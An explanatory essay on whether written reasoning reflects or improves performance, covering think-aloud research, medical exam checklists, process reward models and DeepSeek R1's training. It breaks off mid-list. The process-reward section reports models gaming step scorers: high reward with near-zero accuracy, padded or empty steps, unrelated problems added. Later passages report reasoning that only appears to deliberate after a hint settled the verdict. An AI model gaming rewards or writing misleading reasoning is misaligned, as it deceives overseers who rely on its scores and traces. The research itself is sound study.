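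### When explaining changes the performance

Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts that thinking aloud won't change people's accuracy, since they only voice what they're already attending to. Having to explain should change it, because explaining directs their attention to other things.

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

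Having to explain themselves made people better at the task on average, presumably because they noticed things they would otherwise have missed. This counts against a simple version of the worry that demanding explanations makes people worse. But many volunteers in such experiments are new to the task, so they have less to lose than an expert who already has a reliable shortcut. The improvement also means that the explanation no longer shows how the person would have worked in silence. It may accurately describe a different and better method, just as long multiplication might have turned out to be more accurate than the shortcut in the earlier example.

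Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, found that putting thoughts into words can make some problems harder to solve. They used insight problems, in which people tend to be stuck until they suddenly see the answer. A well-known example is turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. They interrupted people partway through and had some describe their strategy while others did an unrelated task. Those who described their strategy went on to solve fewer problems. In a further experiment, thinking aloud also reduced success on insight problems, but not on problems that people could work through analytically. This contradicts Ericsson and Simon, who expected thinking aloud to be harmless.

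Later experiments have not supported the idea that thinking aloud especially disrupts insight. Fleck and Weisberg (2004), in *The Use of Verbal Protocols as Data*, found that it did no harm on a classic insight problem, in which people try to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and Problem Solving*, gave 80 people a mixture of insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Thinking aloud hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones. The difficulty may therefore be turning pictures into words. If so, thinking aloud could hinder Koedinger and Anderson's geometry experts, who planned by recognising familiar figures in a diagram, more than someone doing algebra.

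### Tasks where written reasoning makes models worse

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning makes language models worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes the clearest case, an artificial grammar task. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They do this quite well by feel, but worse if they have to put their reasoning into words. The models also did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

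Results for newer models are mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests them on letter-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. Given one worked example, the open model Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with its reasoning mode off than on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks where it was already close to perfect. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks. So written reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt performance on tasks that seem suited to quick recognition, at least in a model whose training included a lot of it. Models that were already nearly perfect also had little room to improve.

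On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what someone really meant, because the model could reconsider an overly literal first reading. It hurt on some questions with trick wording or about everyday physics. The paper suggests that the model's first answer to these was sometimes right and that further reasoning gave it a chance to abandon that answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning significantly reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 models on most types of answer, though it did make users wait longer.

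A model may also do too much of a useful kind of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as traces get longer, then peaks and falls. This is hard to interpret because a question's difficulty may explain both the longer trace and the wrong answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers better evidence from questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning went with more failures there too, but limiting its length reduced the problem, so some of the extra text probably did harm.

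These experiments vary whether or how long a model reasons, but none rewards one style of reasoning over another. They also can't be treated as the model equivalent of Fox, Ericsson and Best's result, because a model that writes nothing, unlike a silent person, may not do the calculation at all. Writing out its reasoning therefore usually affects a model's performance more than thinking aloud affects a person's.

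Reasoning can change which answers a model seems to favour. Apsel and Jones asked models to pair words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia, and ran similar tests for other stereotypes. A score of 1 meant that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no overall lean. Turning on reasoning in Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, cut its average score from 0.589 to 0.181. In Gemini 2.5 Flash the score barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.491. Apsel and Jones then tried neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it wasn't weakening learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may interact with the models' safety training. Claude's answers were fairer with reasoning, but someone who saw only those answers would underestimate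 how strongly it made the same associations without reasoning.

The experiments on beliefs also found that models given a list of possible answers often started from the options and constructed a justification for one, instead of working out the answer from the story. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson described. Having the model reason first and then match its conclusion to the options made it less likely to choose a wrong one.

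## Medical examinations that scored students above experienced doctors

The surgeons who left out decisions were teaching, so they were not penalized for the omissions. In one widely used medical examination, a doctor can lose a mark for leaving out a step. This makes the examination the closest human parallel to rewarding a model for the visible steps of its reasoning.

In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), all candidates perform the same tasks at a series of timed stations. At many stations they interview a standardized patient, usually an actor, who presents the same case to everyone. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* describes the two usual ways to score a station. The examiner can mark small parts of the performance yes or no on a checklist, or give an overall rating by judging several areas of skill on a scale.

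If a patient complains of two months of tiredness, the checklist might include a mark each for asking about sleep, appetite, alcohol and mood. A candidate earns the mark by asking, whatever the reason. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, describes two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said suggested migraine. The other asks because those questions are on a list the student goes through with every patient. Both get the marks, though Chumley thinks they are working at very different levels.

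Chumley also explains why the lists tend to contain routine questions. Experts differ greatly in what they would ask a given patient, so a panel keeps only the items that everyone agrees on. Many of these, such as when the symptoms started, require no knowledge of the particular disease.

### Opposite rankings from the same interviews

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents (qualified doctors still training in family medicine) and 14 experienced family physicians. Each person interviewed two standardized patients with psychiatric problems for 15 minutes. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist and gave an overall rating. The participants offered a diagnosis two minutes into the interview and another at the end.

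The experienced physicians scored significantly higher than the students and residents on the overall rating but significantly lower on the checklist. All three groups diagnosed more accurately at the end than at two minutes, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The physicians diagnosed the patients about as well as everyone else, so they seem to have managed without the questions they skipped. But they did not do detectably better, which complicates the usual reading of this experiment, that the checklist produced the wrong ranking. That reading depends on the overall ratings and on the assumption that years of practice make a better doctor. With two cases and 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Examiners can also usually tell a student from a doctor of 50, which might have raised the physicians' ratings. Students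 also prepare for examinations of this kind, which practising doctors have little reason to do.

The physicians spent some of their time on things that a list of questions doesn't reward. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, coded every utterance in interviews by groups of the same kind and size. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. The rest included sympathy, information and summaries of what the patient had told them. The researchers recommend giving marks for these too. However, only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers found the other signs of expertise too subtle to count or classify. A longer checklist might therefore still miss much of what the physicians did well.

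### How medical detail folds into clinical concepts

In *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) suggest why experienced doctors use fewer steps. Medical students learn long chains of cause and effect. In a heart infection, for example, bacteria enter the bloodstream, lodge on a valve and damage it, and each event produces certain symptoms. After students have seen enough patients, they condense these chains into a few clinical concepts, such as "sepsis", that explain the same things. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this knowledge encapsulation. It resembles the chess masters' chunks, but they chose a separate term to stress that doctors can still retrieve the original detail.

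*On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (1993) tested the idea with 24 internists (specialists in adult medicine), 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year, and 24 first-year health sciences students who served as laypeople. Participants had 30 seconds, 75 seconds or three and a half minutes to read a 270-word description of a young man with acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection inside the heart. They then wrote down everything they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body. The ranking of the five groups depended on what the researchers counted.

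| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | Rose with experience |
| Facts recalled after the longest reading time | Medical students recalled the most, and internists recalled fewer than laypeople |
| Length of the explanation | Medical students wrote the most |
| Key concepts included in the explanation | Rose with experience |
| Summaries that condensed several facts into one | Internists wrote five times as many as sixth-year students |

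People partway through their training recall or explain more of a case than either beginners or experts, a pattern called the intermediate effect. One fourth-year student made 42 statements in explaining the case and tried to account for almost every symptom. The student traced the infection to a cat bite, but the researchers gave credit for contaminated needles. An internist with 11 years of experience made 10 statements and never mentioned bacteria. In the internists' accounts, the phrase "septic condition" could stand for 26 of the 71 facts in the text.

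A grader who rewarded detail would have ranked the students first. But Schmidt and Boshuizen also compared each explanation with a list of 11 high-level concepts that were just enough to explain the case, and these scores broadly followed experience. The problem was therefore the choice of rubric rather than the use of written explanations.

When people had only 30 seconds to read, the intermediate effect disappeared, because the students remembered far less while the internists remembered about as much as they did with more time. In a second experiment, participants spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes saying everything they knew about endocarditis, then read the case for 30 seconds. The longer warm-up improved the students' recall but made no difference to the internists'. This is fairly direct evidence that the students relied on detailed knowledge that the internists didn't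 need to call up.

Schmidt and Boshuizen also describe an experiment that bears on faithfulness. Twenty people with different levels of expertise thought aloud as they read a case of pancreatitis, then explained it afterwards. Experts said less about the underlying biology than novices as they worked, but the overlap between the two accounts rose from 14.9% among novices to 56.2% among experts. Schmidt and Boshuizen conclude that the experts had been using the biology tacitly, inside their clinical concepts. If the experts had forgotten it, it should have been missing from both accounts. If they still knew it but no longer used it, it should have appeared only in the later explanation, with little connection to what they had said while working. Experts who repeat a few broad concepts might produce some of the overlap anyway.

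The intermediate effect is less dependable than the theory suggests. Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998), in *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, repeated most of the experiment with four cases and found that recall rose with expertise, because this time the internists remembered much more. The effect returned when Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, gave neurologists heart and lung cases. The neurologists were faster and more accurate than sixth-year students but recalled and explained less. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found similar results in dentistry.

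The instructions may explain some of this variation. *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005) found that telling people to elaborate on a case changed only the experts' recall. Van de Wiel and colleagues likewise conclude that experts can easily represent a case in either condensed or detailed form. Accuracy rose with experience in every experiment that tested both accuracy and detail, but the amount of detail sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Detail is therefore a poor way to tell an expert from an advanced student, even though experts can often supply it on request.

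### The case for checklists

Examiners have a good reason to look at the steps as well as the diagnosis. The US examining body NBME points out in its *Power of Community Webinar Report* (2026) that marking only the conclusion doesn't show learners where their reasoning went wrong. A checklist can at least show a beginner which question they forgot.

Checklists also perform better than their reputation suggests. A systematic review of simulation-based tests found 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, so they usually ranked people in a similar order. Overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists.

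The main challenge to Hodges and colleagues comes from Wood and Pugh (2019), who complain that the Hodges conclusion had become a doctrine based on two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh looked at 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. At 13 of them, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in overall ratings but not in checklist scores. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training. But none of the candidates was an experienced doctor, the group in which Hodges and colleagues had found the lower checklist scores.

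Checklists work best where everyone should do the same thing. Chumley wants to stop using them for diagnostic interviews but considers them ideal for starting an intravenous line or preparing an aircraft for take-off. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports almost perfect agreement between raters (0.99) on a 22-item checklist. The checklist also distinguished people by experience, especially novices from the rest.

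For diagnosis, examiners can shorten the list to the questions that matter most. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), four clinicians took lists of about 20 items for six cases and picked out the items that distinguished between competing diagnoses. The researchers compared the long and short lists on 155 final-year medical students. The standardized patients filled in the short lists more accurately, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 against 0.75. A doctor who goes straight to the decisive question should also lose fewer marks on a short list, although an experiment on students can't confirm that.

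Examiners can also mark how well a candidate performs each item. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* scored each item of a heart ultrasound examination on a five-point scale, and the scores distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians. But doctors often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*.

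An expert may sometimes deserve the lower mark. *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation* tested people on putting a breathing tube into a newborn. Senior doctors who had done more than 100 intubations scored lower on both versions of the checklist but did well on overall ratings. The paper suggests that they assessed the situation quickly and skipped some of the preparation. It still recommends standard preparation, because a doctor who skips it may run into trouble if the intubation is unexpectedly difficult. A test on a routine case can't show whether a skipped step was unnecessary or just didn't matter in that case.

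### Reliable scores and wrong rankings

Suppose a student asks 16 of the 20 questions on a list and an experienced doctor asks 9. Two examiners watch both interviews and agree on every item, so their scores are perfectly reliable, meaning another examiner would reproduce them. If the doctor is better at diagnosis, the ranking is still wrong, and hiring more examiners or training them better will only make them more certain of it. Averaging scores removes errors that differ between examiners, but this error comes from the list they all use.

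Such an error can also stay hidden until the people being graded become more skilled. A beginner who leaves out a question has probably forgotten it, so among beginners a higher score usually means more skill. An expert may leave it out because an earlier answer made it unnecessary. Wood and Pugh's residents were mostly at a stage where the more skilled still completed more items. A medical school that tested a checklist on such residents would have good reason to trust it, and could then misjudge its specialists. A developer who checks a reasoning rubric on weak models runs the same risk when the models improve.

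### What overall ratings reward instead

An expert examiner can recognise a well-chosen question that isn't on the checklist. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgical residents and found that experts' overall ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and better reflected the residents' level of training. Having the experts also fill in a checklist did not improve their ratings.

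But an examiner with more freedom can also reward the wrong things. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, used data from 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing examination. One physician scored each candidate with a checklist and another used a rating scale. In the first of its two studies, the rating scale's items were much more consistent with one another (0.87 and 0.79 for the two cases) than the checklist's (0.55 and 0.64). However, the ratings correlated most strongly with separate scores for how the candidate interacted with the patient. According to the thesis, the ratings may not have measured the intended part of clinical skill.

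The high consistency may even have resulted from this. If a pleasant manner makes an examiner think better of everything a candidate does, the marks for different skills will rise together and the scale will look more reliable. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Confidence could have the same influence, although the thesis did not measure it.

Examiners also differ in how generous they are. In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence*, four expert physicians, each at a different station, rated the history-taking of 36 students. Three gave average marks of about 60%, and the fourth gave 77%. The stations may have differed in difficulty, but a student's mark could clearly depend on the examiner.

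Overall ratings reflect some knowledge as well as manner. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* followed 144 people on an emergency care course. Their overall ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with a written knowledge test, while their checklist scores had a correlation of 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. Neither score would be a good substitute for the knowledge test.

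## Training on human judgments of each reasoning step

Process supervision usually doesn't penalize missing steps the way a medical checklist does, because the grader judges only the steps the model wrote. A short solution can score as well as a long one if it contains no errors. Process supervision should therefore penalize shortcuts less than a checklist does, but this depends on what the grader counts as a good step.

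### From labels to rewards

Software splits a solution into steps, often at line breaks, and then someone labels each step. Suppose a model is asked for the price of nine £3 pens with £5 off, and writes "9 × 3 = 28" and then "28 − 5 = 23". In a common scheme, the labeller finds the first mistake, then marks everything before it correct and everything from there on incorrect. Here the labeller would mark both lines incorrect, although the subtraction is right.

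Developers then train a second model on many such labels. This step scorer, which researchers call a process reward model, estimates after each step of a solution the probability that all the work so far is correct. A developer can grade the whole solution by its lowest step score, so a correct solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 gets a grade of 0.95.

The grades can be used to select solutions or as a reward in training. In selection, the model writes many solutions to a problem and the scorer picks one. This leaves the model unchanged, so the scorer chooses among traces from a model that wasn't trained to score well with it. A reward changes what the model writes, so it can teach the model to exploit the scorer's mistakes or to write up a method it didn't use.

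### Early evidence from mathematics

At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tried both uses on grade-school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). Annotators saw each problem, a correct reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake. They produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. For comparison, the researchers also trained an outcome-based scorer, which learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

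They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of right answers whose trace contained at least one wrong step. For example, in one problem a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly answered 12, but its trace included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers with a single attempt |
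|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 41.1% |
| Imitation | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% | 41.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Outcome-based scorer | 14.2% | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, then reward from outcome-based scorer | Outcome-based scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% | 31.2% |
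| Imitation, then reward from step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% | 34.4% |

To reward steps, the researchers had the model propose 96 versions of each next step, kept the one that the step scorer rated highest, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. The last column shows the effect on the model most clearly, because no scorer helps choose the answer. Rewarding steps that people would call correct cut the error rate from 41.1% to 34.4%, about as much as rewarding right answers did.

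But the step scorer wasn't clearly better than the outcome-based one. The trace errors in the bottom four rows are too close to rank, since disagreement between annotators alone could put the last figure anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%. The outcome-based scorer had also learned to judge steps much as the annotators did. Its predictions matched their step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that wrong steps were easier for it to recognise than wrong answers, which it could check only by solving the problem.

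They expected steps and outcomes to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation rarely leads to the right answer. They point out that written steps needn't represent the reasoning inside the network, so their trace errors measure whether the steps are correct, not whether they reflect that reasoning. Because annotators looked for mistakes, a model wasn't penalized for skipping a step it didn't need. The experiment therefore doesn't test the danger that the research on experts suggests.

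In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to MATH, a set of much harder problems, with far more human labels. They released about 800,000 step labels as PRM800K, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) still treats as the standard example of careful human labelling. Using a scorer trained on these labels, their system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems, significantly more than with a scorer trained on final answers. The labels were more useful when the researchers chose which solutions people labelled.

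Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the 78% doesn't measure what happens when a model learns to write steps that people approve of. The result shows that, on hard problems, solutions whose steps people would approve of are more likely to be correct. It remains the best early evidence that human approval of steps and accuracy can be compatible.

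### Valid, useful or good-looking

A grader asked to find good steps might look for steps that are true, steps that help, or steps that read well. These qualities often coincide, but they don't have to. Here are some invented lines from attempts at 98 × 102:

| Step | Valid? | Useful? | Looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10,000 − 4", with no explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Multiplication is repeated addition." | Yes | No | Yes |
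| "98 × 100 = 9,800 and 98 × 2 = 186, so I add them." | No | No | Yes |
| "Both numbers are 100, so 10,000. Now fix that." | No | Yes | No |

Uesato and colleagues' annotators judged a mixture of validity and usefulness. They counted a step as a major mistake if it made a false statement or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

Automatic labels tend to measure how useful a step is for reaching the right answer. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this removes the need for people to judge each step but ties the labels to the final answer. One version, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), counts the solution so far as correct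 if even one continuation succeeds. It finds the first error by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the section that contains the error.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that these labels can mark a correct step as wrong if the model can't finish the problem, or a wrong step as correct if the model later repairs it. The second error becomes more common as models learn to check their own work. The labels also take considerable computing to produce, with eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps taking about 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

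A scorer that is better at recognising valid steps can be worse at picking right answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on the two kinds of label. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels was best at locating errors, although it had the fewest labels. But when the scorers chose the best of eight solutions, it did worst, and the one trained on continuations did best. The human labels covered only one set of problems, which may explain part of the difference.

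A rubric can also implicitly reward how a step looks. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, requires a good step to be correct, fit the steps before it, show a reasonable direction and be easy to verify. Its rubric tells graders to mark a step bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if the step is right. A correct step that only repeats earlier information gets the middle grade. Restating the question therefore scores higher than a correct leap that takes extensive effort to check, though research on chunks suggests that experts would make such leaps. The rule makes sense for a grader who can't confirm the leap, but the labels give a scorer trained on them no way to distinguish wrong steps from steps that are hard to check.

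### Does preferred-looking reasoning go with right answers?

In *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an Alignment Score that measures how closely a reasoning trace resembles a human-preferred reference. They gave models 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, each with a worked example, and required them to copy the example's style and number of steps.

To compare two traces, they use a language model that judges how sentences relate. For each pair of steps in a trace, it gives the probability that the one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They turn the three probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty:

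H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, H is about 0.57, and if all three are equal, it is about 1.58. The Alignment Score compares the pattern of these values across the model's trace with the pattern across the reference, and is 100 when the two match. H is the same whichever of the three probabilities is 0.9, so the score treats two steps that plainly contradict each other the same as two where one plainly follows from the other. The score also doesn't measure whether any step is true.

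People also had a smaller role in producing the references than the name suggests. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 15,000 candidates. Wang and colleagues discarded those with wrong answers, kept the roughly 2,000 that an AI judge rated above 8.5 out of 10 for readability and coherence, and then checked those themselves. They describe this check as quality assurance and collected no preferences from other people.

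Across eight models, the average Alignment Score correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with scores on three well-known tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Stronger models are probably better both at answering questions and at copying a style, so these correlations don't show that the style helps. In a better test, which held the model fixed, Wang and colleagues sampled several traces per question and kept the one with the highest Alignment Score. Compared with a majority vote, this raised the Alignment Score by 8 points on average and accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Much of the small accuracy gain came from one weak model that was right only about a quarter of the time.

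The strongest reasoning models in the main experiment did best without selection. OpenAI's o1 was right 96.1% of the time with a single plain trace and 94.9% with the best-aligned one, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. In a later test, GPT-5 scored about a percentage point lower with the best-aligned trace than with a majority vote. These differences are small, and the questions were easy for such models. The results suggest that traces can be made to look much more like the preferred kind with little effect on accuracy. Like Lightman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues selected traces and did not train a model to produce them.

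### When step scores become the reward

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to get step judgments without asking people for them. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer that reads ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a scorer judge both the steps and the final answer but rewards it only for judging the answer correctly, in the expectation that it will also learn to check steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) rewards a model for the quality of its proofs as judged by a trained verifier, and adds a second check for faults the verifier has invented. All three are concerned with whether reasoning is valid, in a subject where a step is either right or wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step scorers is still concentrated in such subjects.

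Rewarding steps can still improve a model. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a model trained on data analysis with step rewards scored 78.7% on one test and 64.8% on another, beating a version trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model soon settled into a narrow range of approaches and stopped improving, while the step-rewarded model kept exploring.

But a learned scorer makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores will find them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on step scores alone and got rewards above 0.9 out of 1 with accuracy below 4%. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models attempted the assigned problem and then added unrelated problems they could solve. When 40% of the reward came from the average step score, they also wrote more and more steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that some models produced empty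 or meaningless responses, and that one trained with a different scorer put its entire solution into one long step.

These traces became longer or shorter to suit the scoring formula, regardless of how much working the problems needed. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that step scorers are a poor choice for the main reward, and DeepSeek-AI decided against learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason. These failures are obvious enough that a developer who also checked answers would notice them. A model that still answers correctly but adds good-looking steps that do nothing would be much harder to catch.

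### Measuring which steps matter

Catching it would require knowing which steps do something. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this directly, by asking how much a step changes the model's chance of ending up where it did:

advantage of a step = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

The final answer here is the one the model gave, whether right or wrong. To estimate the chance of reaching that answer, Du and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it did.

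Their main example comes from a long attempt at a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error "in the problem setup" and that it would check. Some 85 steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks read almost the same, but the first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

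Du and colleagues ran this analysis on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, turning off their thinking mode (a longer style of reasoning). Each model wrote 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems. The researchers also tested the smallest model with thinking mode on, using fewer problems. Fifty continuations are too few to detect a small change at a single step, so the researchers looked for points where the chance moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. When they split the continuations in half, at least 97% of the consequential steps found with one half also passed the test with the other.

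Consequential steps were rare. In the smallest model, they made up about 2% of all steps without thinking mode and an even smaller share with it. In that model's correct responses without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the types of step most often consequential. Graders therefore have some reason to favor self-checking, but they can't assume that a particular check was consequential.

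Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the consequential steps from the text by asking them to rate every step. Guessing would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best of these models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065. Judges trained for the task, which the researchers call critics, scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a right answer.

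The gap was just as wide among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest. Of these steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, but only 8% to 16% in right ones. This may be partly because small models often produce a wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a critic can do well by picking the last line. Blunders may also be easier to spot than insights. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which of its steps mattered. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better.

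If the finding holds for stronger models, a grader reading a correct solution can check whether its steps are valid and look good, but will struggle to tell which ones helped. Rewarding steps that look useful would then reward the empty self-check as readily as the one that found the wrong sign.

### What a step with no advantage can still do

A step can have a low advantage even if the model could not have left it out. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The model has to work out one part of it, but because it was going to do that anyway, its chance of success is the same before and after. Similarly, if a model can only multiply 98 by 102 by writing "10,000 − 4", and always does write it, that line gets zero advantage even though the model needs it. Advantage measures where a response could have gone another way, not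 whether the model needed its written working.

A hint in the question can remove most of these consequential steps. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 online posts and asked whether each poster was in the wrong. Readers had judged that all of them were. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When the question included an expert's opinion that the poster was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model gave the same verdict as the expert 95% of the time. These responses still read as if the model were weighing the case, but the verdict was usually settled before the reasoning began.

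Turning points were also scarce where the models did well. Du and colleagues counted the responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from before its first step through to the end. Thinking mode raised the share of these responses from 24% to 61% in the smallest model. Without thinking mode, the share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. Nearly all of the increase came from problems that the weaker version had never, at any step, been more likely than not to solve. They conclude that size and thinking mode help mainly by making more problems effectively solved from the start, rather than by helping models recover partway through.

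This resembles the geometry expert who had a plan within 13 seconds and spent the rest of the time writing it up. In both cases, greater skill mostly means that fewer problems are still in doubt when the visible work starts. But the figure for thinking mode may be too high, because the researchers left out responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. Those responses probably included many of the hardest problems. Some of the easier problems may also have been in the models' training data.

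The comparison also has a deeper weakness, which is that the expert already had the key inferences before he explained them. A model with a high chance of success at its first step will probably reach the answer if it keeps writing, but it may need every line to get there. Making the model answer directly, with no room for working, as Ariel and colleagues did, would better test whether it had already recognised the solution or could only work it out reliably.

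## How DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable

DeepSeek-AI chose not to reward reasoning with a learned step scorer, but it still wanted R1's reasoning traces to read well. It first trained R1-Zero with almost no constraint on how it reasoned. It then trained R1 using several methods that favored traces people like to read, and published scores for both models and the stages in between.

### R1-Zero, rewarded for right answers

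Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct final answer, which software could check, and one for format, which only required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. The researchers did not require anything else, such as reflection or a particular method, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore.

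During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students. Its traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, though longer traces may explain some of that increase. Training didn't reward these words directly, so attempts that included such checks were presumably right more often.

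The traces were also hard to read. They mixed languages, and the text after the trace gave only the final answer, with no explanation.

DeepSeek-AI argues that human-written solutions would have been poor training examples because they tend to leave out reflection and checking, just as the geometry experts' finished proofs left out the search. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) partly tests this. The researchers turned a 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on just 20 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Human-written traces worked less well, even after several rounds of editing. The researchers suspect that QwQ's traces had qualities that are hard to reproduce, so missing checks may be only part of the explanation. QwQ also comes from the same family as the base model, which may have made its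 traces easier to learn from.

### Rewriting the traces

To make R1, DeepSeek-AI went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable traces, which it calls cold-start data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company produced them:

1. R1-Zero made several attempts at each of several thousand problems.
2. Filters kept attempts with a correct answer and a readable format, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
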